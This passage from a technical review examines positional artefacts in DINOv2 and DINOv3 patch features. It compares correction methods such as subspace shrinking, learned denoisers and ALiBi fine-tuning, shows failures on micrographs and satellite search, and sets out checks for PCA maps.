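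Estimating the directions from five or ten images with little content, instead of one noise image, made almost no difference. Segmentation on a version of COCO reached 57.7 mIoU, compared with 57.6 using the noise image and 54.5 without any correction. Averaging the features of 12 flipped and warped copies of each photograph reached 56.5 but required 12 passes through the model per image.

### Shrinking the directions instead

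Pareidolic Subspace Calibration, the method of Lin and colleagues, shrinks the spatially coherent noise directions $v_1,\dots,v_s$, of which DINOv3 Base has 13 and DINOv2 Base 62. It subtracts the average noise feature before computing them. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the noise response along $v_j$, the method multiplies each feature's coordinate along $v_j$ by

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{median}_{k>s}\,\lambda_k}{\lambda_j}}$$

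which amounts to

$$\tilde x = x - \sum_{j=1}^{s}(1-\alpha_j)(v_j\cdot x)\,v_j$$

On the noise image, each of these directions then has the same variance as a typical direction outside the set. The same factors apply to every photograph. No $\alpha_j$ is zero, so dividing by the factors recovers the original features.

For DINOv3 Base, correcting the keys raised TokenCut's score on VOC07 from 42.5 to 68.1 per cent, close to DINO's 68.7. For DINOv2 Base, the score rose from 47.7 to 65.4. Much of the improvement came from reducing one kind of error. With the original keys, TokenCut often missed the object and returned a box that ran along two borders and covered at least 40 per cent of the image, as one would expect if a broad gradient determined the cut. This happened in 34 to 58 per cent of images before the correction, depending on the model, and in 3 to 17 per cent after it.

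The score depends heavily on which directions are shrunk. Shrinking 13 random directions in DINOv3 Base left the score at 42.6. Shrinking the first 4 noise directions raised it to 65.2, but shrinking the first 64 gave only 62.2, less than the 68.1 from the selected 13. In DINOv2 Base, shrinking the first 4 directions was not enough, and the score fell to 43.2. Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, lowered the scores of both models.

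Lin and colleagues report higher scores for their method than for registers, RASA and the denoiser from Denoising Vision Transformers on every model they compared. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it uses attention keys, which they designed the method for. The denoiser was built for output features, and on keys it lowered DINOv2 Base's score to 40.2. The comparison also leaves out the projection from *INSID3*. On output features, which most PCA maps show, calibration raised DINOv3 Base's score from 47.5 to 57.8, a smaller gain than on keys but still substantial.

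Segmentation with a trained linear layer stayed at 51.7 mIoU on ADE20K. Such a layer can undo the shrinking by increasing its weights. Calibration therefore helps methods that compare features directly, such as clustering and PCA, much more than methods that learn from labels.

### Deletion and shrinking in three dimensions

To see how these corrections differ, suppose patch features have three channels. On a noise image, the first channel is −8 in the left half and 8 in the right half, so its variance is 64. The other two channels each have a variance of 1 and no spatial pattern. The average feature is (0, 0, 10).

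Now take four patches from a photograph of a dog. In the first channel, the ear adds 4 to the positional pattern:

- the dog's flank, on the left: (−8, 2, 10)
- the dog's flank, on the right: (8, 2, 10)
- grass, on the left: (−8, −2, 10)
- the dog's ear, on the left: (−4, 2, 10)

The first channel is the only coherent noise direction, and its shrinking factor is $\sqrt{1/64} = 1/8$. The table gives the squared distance from the left flank to each of the other patches. The last row gives these distances after subtracting the noise pattern itself, which is −8 on the left and 8 on the right.

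| Correction | Right flank | Grass | Ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| Deleting the direction | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Shrinking the direction | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Subtracting the pattern | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Without a correction, the left flank's features are much closer to those of the grass beside it than to those of the right flank of the same dog. All three corrections fix this. Deletion also makes the features of the ear and the flank identical, so no later step can separate them. Shrinking leaves a difference of 0.5 between them, which a trained layer could multiply by eight but which would barely affect a clustering method.

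Shrinking a positional direction, unlike deleting it, can leave the gradient in a PCA map looking as strong as before. The shrunken direction normally drops out of the first three components, because several of the hundreds of other directions then have more variance. If it stays in the first three, the colour scaling stretches it back to the full range.

Subtracting the pattern measured on noise keeps the ear distinct, but it removes the gradient only if the pattern is equally strong in the photograph. If the photograph's gradient ran from −4 to 4, subtracting one that runs from −8 to 8 would leave a reversed gradient, from 4 to −4.

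The example also shows why it matters whether one centres the noise features. Without centring, the singular value decomposition finds the main directions of

$$\frac1N F_{noise}^\top F_{noise} = \Sigma_{noise} + \mu\mu^\top$$

where $\Sigma_{noise}$ is the covariance and $\mu$ the average feature. Here, the average adds 100 to the third channel, for a total of 101, so the third channel outranks the first, which has 64. Deleting one direction would then remove the third channel and leave the whole gradient in place.

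*INSID3* does not centre its noise features, so their average takes up about one of the 500 directions it deletes. The positional directions are still removed. Deleting the average may even help with matching, because a large component shared by all patches makes every pair look similar. It does not help a PCA map, because PCA subtracts the mean anyway, and it also removes any content that varies along that direction.

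### Fitting the pattern from many crops

Denoising Vision Transformers estimates the positional pattern from photographs. It assumes that such artefacts stay on the same cells of the patch grid however a photograph is cropped, while content moves with the scene. A dog's ear, for example, lands on a different cell in each crop.

For each photograph, Yang and colleagues take 768 random crops, some of them flipped, and run them all through the model. They then fit two functions to the output. The content field $\mathcal F$ is a small network that takes a location in the original photograph and returns a feature. The artefact field $\mathcal G$ is a table with one vector per grid cell, and all crops share it. For a patch with feature $y$, from location $c$ in the photograph and cell $p$ of the grid, the prediction is $\hat y = \mathcal F(c) + \mathcal G(p)$, and the loss is

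$$\mathcal{L}_{dist} = 1 - \cos(y,\hat y) + \|y-\hat y\|$$

Halfway through, they freeze $\mathcal G$ and add a small network that predicts a residual $\Delta$ from the raw feature, to account for interactions between content and position. The prediction becomes $\mathcal F(c)+\mathcal G(p)+\Delta$, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{dist} + 0.1\,\big\|\big(y-\mathcal F(c)-\mathcal G(p)\big)-\Delta\big\| + 0.02\,\|\Delta\|_1$$

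The first term now trains only the content field, and the other two train only the residual network. The last term keeps the residual small, so that it doesn't absorb content. After fitting, $\mathcal F$ provides the cleaned features.

The method's weak point is its assumption that an ear has the same content feature in every crop. A tight crop may show the ear without the rest of the dog, and a vision transformer's patch features depend on context. The method may therefore discard some information about the surroundings.

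In an ablation using nearest-neighbour segmentation on VOC 2012, raw DINOv2 features scored 65.4 mIoU. Fitting a content field without an artefact field raised the score to 67.8, adding the artefact field raised it to 70.8, and adding the residual raised it to 70.9. More than two fifths of the total gain therefore came from the first step, which only combines many crops.

Fitting one photograph takes 100 to 160 seconds. Because each fit is separate, features from different photographs may also no longer be comparable. Yang and colleagues therefore fit 10,000 photographs, which at that speed adds up to about 280 to 440 machine-hours, and use the results to train a denoiser. The denoiser $D$ is a single transformer block that turns raw features into clean ones in one pass, with the loss

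$$\mathcal{L}_{D} = 1-\cos\big(D(y),\mathcal F\big) + \|D(y)-\mathcal F\|$$

The denoiser takes about two hours to train on eight graphics cards and adds about 8 per cent to the model's size. The table gives segmentation scores (mIoU) for Base models with a linear layer, without and with the denoiser.

| Model | VOC 2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 63.0 → 66.2 | 31.0 → 32.4 |
| DeiT-III | 70.6 → 73.4 | 32.7 → 36.6 |
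| CLIP | 77.8 → 79.0 | 40.5 → 41.1 |
| DINOv2 | 83.6 → 84.8 | 47.3 → 48.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 83.6 → 84.5 | 48.2 → 49.3 |

Every model improves, including DINOv2 with registers. But DINO has very few visible artefacts and still gains more on VOC than DINOv2, so artefact removal is probably not the only reason. The denoiser also learns to reproduce features that combine hundreds of crops, which helped on its own in the ablation. Results on depth estimation are mixed, with a small gain for DINOv2 and a small loss for DeiT-III. The largest improvement is in object discovery with LOST, where DINOv2 Base rises from 30.8 to 58.0 per cent on VOC 2007.

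A denoiser that processes each patch separately lowered DINOv2's VOC score from 83.6 to 82.2. The correction therefore seems to need information from other patches, which a fixed projection applied to each patch separately can't use.

### Retraining with ALiBi

Pawlowsky and colleagues replace the positional encoding that allows the pattern to form. They set the position vectors of a trained DINOv2 Small to zero, add ALiBi's distance penalty to every attention layer, and fine-tune the model on COCO-Stuff photographs to reproduce its original features. They do the same with DINOv3 Small+, replacing its rotary encoding.

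Blanking four channels leaves positional patterns in the rest of the training target. The method works because the retrained model can hardly reproduce these patterns. The researchers also tried cleaner targets, averaged over transformed copies of each image, but these took more computation and brought no improvement.

The model separates classes about as well after its positional encoding is changed or removed. In a short segmentation test on ADE20K, the original DINOv2, the ALiBi version and a version with no positional encoding all scored between 0.235 and 0.240 mIoU. The main drawback of running the ALiBi version is that it uses more memory, because it stores the distance between every pair of patches. For an image of 1,500 by 1,500 pixels, memory use rises from 240 to 765 megabytes.

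### How much position is left?

Pawlowsky and colleagues compared several of these corrections with their coordinate probe. The table gives the $R^2$ on micrographs and on white noise.

| Model | Micrographs | White noise |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| with four channels blanked | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| with the denoiser | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| with ALiBi | −0.06 | −0.91 |
| DINOv3 Small+ | 0.97 | 0.98 |
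| with ALiBi | −0.31 | −0.94 |

A negative $R^2$, worse than always guessing the centre, can arise because the probe learns from so few patches. If the features contain no usable information about position, the probe fits accidents in its few training patches, and its predictions elsewhere are scattered at random. Suppose these predictions have the right average but are unrelated to the true positions. Their scatter then adds to the error, and

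$$R^2 \approx -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

In that case, a score of −0.06 means that the predictions stay close to the centre, and a score of −0.91 means that they vary almost as widely as the true positions. Neither score means that the probe has reversed left and right, and −0.91 does not indicate less positional information than −0.06.

The denoiser's score of 0.80 is surprisingly high for a method that targets positional artefacts. The denoiser weakened left-to-right gradients but strengthened top-to-bottom ones. Yang and colleagues report a larger reduction. Their score for the most positional single channel of DINOv2 fell from 0.44 in the raw features to 0.22 in the content field. But they measured the content field rather than the denoiser's output, and the probe can combine weak traces of position from many channels.

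The probe is also a poor test of shrinking because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a linear model can compensate for it. Calibrated features could score as high as the originals even if their PCA maps and clusters look completely different. A correction can also lower the probe score by removing ramps but leave a fine grid in the map.

### The case against removing everything

Position is sometimes useful. *INSID3* uses the projected features only for matching between images. It groups patches within an image using the original features because, according to the paper, spatial structure helps there. The paper also gives the example of sky, which a model can recognise more easily if the features indicate that a patch is near the top of the image.

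This seems to conflict with the object discovery results, where reducing position helped grouping within a single image, but the two methods group patches differently. *INSID3* first merges similar patches into many small regions, and a preference for nearby patches probably keeps those regions compact. TokenCut divides the whole image in two, so a broad positional gradient can determine the cut.

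Object detection gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues found no improvement when they trained a detector on denoised features. They suspected that the detector needed position to place its boxes, so they added a fixed sinusoidal encoding to the denoised features. This raised DINOv2's score on VOC from 81.4 to 81.9, while adding the same encoding to the original features gave 81.5. Removing an uncontrolled pattern and adding a known one may therefore work better than either step alone, though the differences are small.

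Mizrahi, Zaretzky and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticDino*, argue that complete removal makes it much harder to model how objects and points relate in space. Their method enlarges feature maps and corrects artefacts by moving features around:

$$\hat f_{u,v} = f_{\vec F(u,v)}$$

For each output pixel, a small network uses the image to choose another location, and the pixel takes its whole feature from there. No channel changes separately, so the method can replace a feature with a better one from nearby but can't subtract a gradient from it. A simple network could still predict coordinates from the resulting features, which Mizrahi and colleagues regard as an advantage. However, this test doesn't show that a task would suffer without positional information.

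Fine-tuning with ALiBi can make features less consistent across an object as well as removing positional patterns. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a photograph of a dog from 518 to 1,246 pixels on a side, patches on the dog's head kept similar features in the original DINOv2 and DINOv3. In the ALiBi version of DINOv2, the features varied with local colour and texture instead, and the head no longer appeared as one region. The version without any positional encoding did even worse. Fine-tuning without rescaling the distances to a fixed range reduces the problem but brings back some of the positional bias.

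## When do these patterns mislead, and how can one check for them?

Positional patterns do the most harm when a method compares patch features directly or learns from a few labels, especially if the image has little content to outweigh the pattern. In the similarity maps of *INSID3*, for example, DINOv3's false matches typically fell on uniform background. Work with electron micrographs often meets both conditions, and some of the clearest errors come from it.

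### Battery micrographs

To study a battery electrode, researchers cut a flat cross-section with an ion beam or a laser and image it in an electron microscope. The electrode is porous, so material deeper in the sample shows through the pores and can look like part of the cut surface. Software has to label this material as pore, or any statistics computed from the image will be wrong. Conventional image filters don't distinguish it well from the cut surface, and vision transformer features have helped.

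Pawlowsky and colleagues tested several models on this task with trainable segmentation, in which a user marks a few strokes for each class and a classifier labels the remaining pixels. They standardised the feature channels, reduced them to nine principal components, enlarged the result to image size, and added conventional measurements such as blurs and edge filters. For each image, they kept the labels, conventional measurements and classifier settings the same across models, so only the transformer features differed.

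The choice of model made little difference on an ordinary photograph. On images of a lithium-ion cathode and a silicon–graphite anode, however, the DINOv2 segmentation depended on where a pixel lay in the frame, and its errors varied mainly from left to right. Adding the denoiser from Denoising Vision Transformers changed the direction to top-to-bottom, and with or without it, some classes were missing in the centre or at the bottom. The ALiBi models gave much more even results. Four more cathode images, including one with cracks and one with two particle sizes, showed similar differences.

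Sparse labels make such errors likely. If the few strokes for "pore" happen to lie further left than those for "particle", position separates the labelled pixels just as well as texture does, and the labels give the classifier no basis for choosing the feature that will hold elsewhere. Pawlowsky and colleagues acknowledge that their labels were adversarial in this sense because they were few and spread across the image. More labels, placed closer together, can improve the results with the other models.

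In a second experiment, the problem shrank as labels accumulated. The experiment used micrographs of nickel superalloys, five for training and 17 for testing. In each round, a program added one correct stroke per class to each training image, for a total of 15 strokes. Segmentation initially scored 0.57 mIoU with the ALiBi version of DINOv2 and 0.29 with the original. The best scores were 0.75 and 0.69, respectively. Pawlowsky and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to positional bias, but ALiBi fine-tuning also makes features follow local texture more closely, which may help on micrographs.

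A strongly positional model can still be the better choice. In a comparison of DINO, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and other models on the battery images alone, the self-supervised models, despite their positional patterns, did better than the supervised ones. With conventional measurements added, the less positional models did better.

Three of the same researchers had encountered this problem before. *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025) shows a clear gradient in the PCA map of a micrograph. The gradient was a useful warning in this case, because a classifier trained on the mapped features alone segmented the image poorly. Conventional features, which are computed the same way across the frame, worked even when the labels were unevenly placed.

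Positional patterns could also affect which images a microscope takes. *AutoRASOR* describes a system that steers an electron microscope without a human operator. One of its rules repeatedly zooms in on the patch whose DINOv3 feature is farthest from those already chosen. On a uniform sample, a positional gradient would make patches on opposite sides of the frame look most different, so the microscope would tend to zoom in on them because of their position, not their content. The system therefore takes its features from layer 5, where averaged similarity maps showed less positional bias than in later layers. Those maps support the choice of layer but don't measure how often the last layer's features would have misdirected the microscope.

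### False ceilings and floors

Ordinary photographs can produce the same kind of error when a method groups patches from many images without labels. To make positional patterns visible, Yu and colleagues pooled the patch features of COCO-Stuff photographs and divided them into 27 clusters with k-means, using cosine similarity. They enlarged the features to the size of each image and assigned every pixel to the nearest cluster centre. They then paired each cluster with one of 27 human-labelled classes, choosing the pairing that agreed best with the labels over the whole test set. Each cluster therefore has the same name and colour in every image, which makes it easy to spot a cluster that always occupies the same part of the frame.

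In the output features of DINOv3 Large, regions along the top of the images fell into the cluster paired with "ceiling" and regions along the bottom into the one paired with "floor", whatever the photographs showed. Parts of the left and right borders fell into a cluster paired with "solid". DINOv3 Base had a weaker version of the problem, only at the bottom. The names come from the pairing step, so they don't mean the model recognised ceilings in these places. A cluster that occupies the top of every image overlaps best with a class that people often label there.

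Other models had their own recurring regions, such as a vehicle-like segment in the lower centre in iBOT. DINOv2 Large was about as positional as DINOv3 Large, but the version with registers largely avoided the effect, though its clusters were noisier. Registers, or the separate training run that comes with them, may therefore weaken positional patterns somewhat, but they don't remove them. Lin and colleagues' noise index is also lower for DINOv2 with registers, which is consistent with this.

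To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues used the normalised mutual information between grid position and class, $I(P;C)/H(C)$. The numerator is a sum with one term for each class $c$:

$$I_c=\sum_p f_{pc}\,\log\frac{f_{pc}}{f_p\,f_c}$$

Here $f_{pc}$ is the fraction of test-set pixels that lie at position $p$ and have class $c$, and $f_p$ and $f_c$ are the fractions at position $p$ and in class $c$. If class and position were independent, every logarithm would be zero. In DINOv3 Large, $I_c$ was unusually high for "floor", "ceiling" and "solid".

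Real content also scores above zero, so the score means little without a baseline. If sky fills the top half of every second photograph and never appears elsewhere, it covers a quarter of all pixels, and the normalised score for sky against everything else is 0.38, even though every label is correct. A false cluster that fills the top quarter of every photograph covers the same area but scores 1. Yu and colleagues therefore used the score of the human labels as a baseline. They also averaged the label maps over the whole test set and compared the result with the average of the human labels.

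Across models, layers and types of feature, a higher positional score went with poorer segmentation (correlation −0.59). This is partly built into the measures, since a cluster that depends on position more than the human labels do must disagree with them somewhere. The models also differ in other ways. A stronger positional effect doesn't harm every task. DINOv3 Large, which has a stronger effect than DINOv3 Base, matched keypoints between images slightly better (60.3 per cent against 57.9).

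Lin and colleagues provide better causal evidence because they changed features within the same model. They clustered the attention keys of COCO-Stuff images into 27 groups before and after shrinking the positional directions. mIoU rose from 3.3 to 13.1 for DINOv3 Base and from 7.6 to 15.1 for DINOv2 Base. The experiment used keys, so it doesn't directly test the false ceilings and floors in the outputs of DINOv3 Large.

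### Satellite search

*Lens* (Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for satellite images. An analyst clicks on one place, such as an irrigated field, and the tool finds patches with similar DINOv3 features across thousands of image tiles. If features depend on position, a patch in the corner of one tile will tend to match patches in the corners of other tiles.

To see how often this happens, the researchers took 300 pairs of tiles and found each patch's best match in the other tile. The match was in the same grid cell 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.39 per cent expected by chance. After they removed the positional directions, the rate dropped to 0.8 per cent. These figures probably understate the effect, because a match one cell away doesn't count. Removing the directions also improved the search for all eight types of land cover. The mean F1 score,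 which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.276 to 0.349.

### Where position does little harm

The same correction hardly affected searches for whole tiles, which compare one pooled feature per tile. It changed the median similarity between tiles by at most 0.012. Pooling over all positions gives every tile nearly the same positional contribution, so position doesn't favor one match over another.

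Position also has little effect on models trained on many labelled images. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a linear segmentation head on VOC 2012. To test it, they shifted, flipped or rotated each image, computed the features, undid the change on the feature grid, and applied the head. Shifts wrapped around, so whatever left the frame on one side came back on the other. The table gives the mIoU for DINOv2 and the two versions they fine-tuned.

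| Model | Original | Shifted | Flipped upside down | Rotated 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| No positional encoding | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 |
| ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.499 | 0.445 |

Shifting the images lowered DINOv2's score by only 0.002. Objects of each class appeared in many parts of the frame in the head's training data, so position predicted class poorly and training gave it little weight.

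In the flip and rotation tests, the model without positional encoding lost as much as the others. It has no access to position, so its loss must come from the altered content. Turning a photograph upside down also turns the pixels inside every patch upside down, which changes the features. These two tests therefore measure sensitivity to orientation as well as position, so a large drop doesn't by itself indicate a positional pattern.

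In some images, position is real information. Pawlowsky and colleagues mention layered materials, fixed experimental set-ups and samples with spatial gradients. They suggest starting from features with little positional bias and adding coordinates as separate channels, so that the user can choose whether to give them to the classifier.

### Six checks for a PCA map

The checks below are ordered from least to most effort. Published experiments support each in some form, but several of the numerical comparisons are inferences from how PCA works, and nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

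Two maps are comparable only if they use the same layer, image size and principal directions. A new fit can flip or swap components, which Siméoni and colleagues had to account for in their figures. Unless a check requires a new fit, it's best to keep the directions $v_k$ from the original map and compute new scores along them.

#### Plot the patch norms beside the map

High-norm patches can be identified by computing patch norms before the final LayerNorm and looking for a separate group with very large values. If the specks in the map match the patches in that group, they are high-norm patches. Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues tested this comparison on several models. In DINOv2 Large, norms drop at the last layer, so the layer before it is more informative.

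A normal-looking norm plot says nothing about positional patterns. DINOv2 Base has no separate high-norm group, yet its features are strongly positional.

It also helps to draw the map both with and without the final LayerNorm, especially for DINOv3. Yu and colleagues found that applying it raised DINOv3's clustering score by more than 15 points for both Base and Large, while the scores of the nine other models they compared changed by at most 6.4 points in either direction. They don't identify the reason, but a possible explanation is the few channels with very large values that Siméoni and colleagues found in DINOv3.

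#### Run noise through the model

Create a white-noise image of the same size as the photograph and compute its features. Lin and colleagues drew each pixel value independently around mid-grey, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the full range. Use several noise images, because only a pattern that recurs in all of them is positional. Then compute the noise features' scores along the photograph's own principal directions:

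$$s_{ik} = (n_i - \bar n)\cdot v_k$$

where $n_i$ is the feature of patch $i$ in the noise image and $\bar n$ their average. If $s_{ik}$ forms the same gradient as the photograph's scores $t_{ik}$, the model can produce that gradient without any content.

Lin and colleagues and *INSID3* tested noise as a way to find positional directions, but comparing the two sets of scores is an inference from that work. A high correlation between the scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because two straight gradients at an angle $\theta$ have a correlation of $\cos\theta$. Even if their directions are unrelated, the correlation is above 0.7 or below −0.7 about half the time. A match on a finer pattern, or on several components, is more convincing. The check can't show how strong the pattern is in the photograph, because features respond differently to noise.

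A constant grey image can help to find positional directions, but it's a poor guide to how much they matter because it can exaggerate their effect. All its patches are identical, so there is no random variation to compare the pattern with, and the colour scaling stretches even a very faint positional effect or a rounding error to full contrast. In DINOv3 Base, Lin and colleagues' rule for selecting spatially coherent directions picked 13 with white noise and 256 with constant grey. Correcting the model with the grey image's directions still improved object discovery, but less than using those from white noise. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues also obtained a useful correction from a constant image by keeping only its 64 strongest directions.

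Alternatively, one can shuffle the patches of a real image, which keeps the content realistic. Mannes and colleagues did this inside the network, but for a model with non-overlapping patches, cutting the image along the patch grid and rearranging the squares should have the same effect. Any spatial structure that survives in many different shuffles comes from position. As a baseline, Mannes and colleagues also remove the positional signal. Removing this signal from an unshuffled image is not a clean test, because the model depends on it. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues report that switching off DINOv3's rotary encoding degrades the features.

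#### Shift or flip the image and undo the change

To check for a positional pattern, one can shift the image, compute the features, and shift the feature grid back. This returns content to its original place but displaces a positional pattern. The shift should be a whole number of patches so that each patch contains the same pixels as before.

Small shifts are hard to read because a linear gradient moved slightly differs from the original only by a constant, except in the strip that wrapped around, and subtracting the mean removes that constant. A shift of half the width is much easier to read. A positional gradient now rises to the middle of the image, drops abruptly, and rises again, while a gradient that belongs to the content stays a single gradient. A half-width shift misses any grid that repeats an even number of times across the image, because the shifted grid lines up with the original.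 A second shift of about a third of the width catches most of these grids.

Flipping gives a simple estimate of how much of a left-to-right gradient is positional. Let $\alpha$ be the slope due to position and $\beta$ the slope due to content. After flipping the image and flipping the features back, position has changed sign and content has not:

$$m_1 = \beta + \alpha, \qquad m_2 = \beta - \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{m_1-m_2}{2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{m_1+m_2}{2}$$

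where $m_1$ is the slope in the original map and $m_2$ the slope after the flip. This assumes that the mirrored content has the same features, which is reasonable for a texture without a preferred direction but not for text or for a photograph turned upside down. Flips also miss any pattern that is symmetrical about the centre, such as matching bands on both sides. Pawlowsky and colleagues report that earlier attempts to average features over flips and rotations failed to reduce such patterns.

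Pawlowsky and colleagues tested shifts and flips on a trained segmentation head, not on PCA maps. Applying them to a PCA map is an inference, and so is the formula for the slopes.

#### Average over unrelated images

Fit one PCA to patches from many unrelated images, compute each image's scores, and average them cell by cell. In terms of the overall average $\mu$, the positional part $a_p$ and the image-specific part $c_p(x)$, the average feature at position $p$ is

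$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}F_p(x_j) = \mu + a_p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_p(x_j)$$

The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if the images are unrelated. If the standard deviation of the content is three times the size of the positional pattern, a single map may not show the pattern. In the average of 100 images, the remaining content variation is less than a third of the pattern's size. High-norm patches also mostly average out, because their positions vary.

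The images must share one PCA, because the sign of a component can differ between separate fits, which would cancel the pattern in the average. The average should use the scores rather than the colours, which clipping has already altered.

Several studies have used similar averages. Yu and colleagues averaged cluster labels, *AutoRASOR* averaged similarity maps, and Doshi and colleagues averaged the features themselves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) averages the activations of learned features to find position detectors, which respond to particular rows, columns or patches in early layers and have more diffuse patterns in deeper layers. Averaging the scores of a PCA map is a small extrapolation from these methods.

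Typical image layout, such as sky at the top, also remains after averaging. Using texture images reduces this problem. For photographs, averaging human-annotated labels shows roughly how much layout to expect.

#### Refit with scaling and look at more components

One check is to standardise every channel, fit a new PCA, and compare its map with the original. If a gradient fades, as in the maps of Pawlowsky and colleagues, it was probably concentrated in a few high-variance channels, but it may still affect later steps. The classifiers in the battery experiment, for example, received standardised features and still segmented by position.

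Plotting components four to nine can reveal a positional pattern that a colour map of the first three leaves out. Each component is shown in grey with its share of the variance, and all use the same brightness scale so that a weak component doesn't look as important as a strong one. This check can still miss a pattern spread thinly over many components.

#### Remove the positional directions and compare

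Estimate positional directions from centred noise features, remove them from the photograph's features, and draw the map again along the original $v_k$. If the directions form the columns of a matrix $B$, the following number shows how much of component $k$ lies among them:

$$q_k = \|B^\top v_k\|^2$$

$q_k$ ranges from 0 to 1. A component unrelated to $B$ would have a $q_k$ of about $s/d$, where $s$ is the number of directions removed and $d$ is the number of channels. With 13 directions out of 768, this baseline is under 0.02, so a $q_k$ of 0.8 would be a strong sign that the component follows directions the model also uses for noise. With 500 out of 1,024, as in *INSID3*'s correction of DINOv3 Large, the baseline is about 0.49, so a high $q_k$ is much weaker evidence.

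*INSID3* compares similarity maps before and after the correction, and Fel and colleagues refitted a PCA after removing position. Keeping the original directions and computing $q_k$ are inferred steps. A real contrast can disappear, because content can vary along the same directions as position. A contrast that remains may still be positional if it lies along a direction that the noise image didn't reveal.

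### A gradient on a uniform texture

Suppose a PCA map of a micrograph's DINOv3 features changes steadily from red on the left to blue on the right, even though the sample is a fine powder that should look the same everywhere. The gradient could come from the model, the sample, or the microscope, for example if the image is slightly brighter on one side.

The norm plot shows no separate group of high-norm patches, so such patches are not responsible for the gradient. On all five white-noise images, scores along the first component rise from left to right. The model can therefore produce this gradient by itself, but the powder could still have a gradient of its own.

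Flipping separates the two. Say the first component's scores rise by 20 across the original image, and fall by 16 after the image is flipped and the features are flipped back. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{20-(-16)}{2} = 18, \qquad \beta = \frac{20+(-16)}{2} = 2$$

so about nine tenths of the slope is positional. If the gradient belonged entirely to the image, the scores would have risen by 20 both times. A half-width shift should agree, with an abrupt drop in the middle of the map and only a slight overall rise.

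Averaging can mislead if the microscope makes one side brighter in every image. That gradient recurs at the same place, just as a positional pattern does, so an average over images from the same microscope would contain both. Averaging over micrographs from other instruments, or over unrelated textures, avoids the problem. The flip test isn't affected, because flipping the digital image also flips the gradient.

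Scaling the channels might move the gradient to the fourth or fifth component. That would improve the picture, but a classifier trained on a few strokes could still use the gradient. Removing the noise directions should take away most of the slope. The remaining rise of 2 could come from the microscope or the powder. Plotting the average brightness of each column of pixels would show whether uneven lighting is a likely cause.
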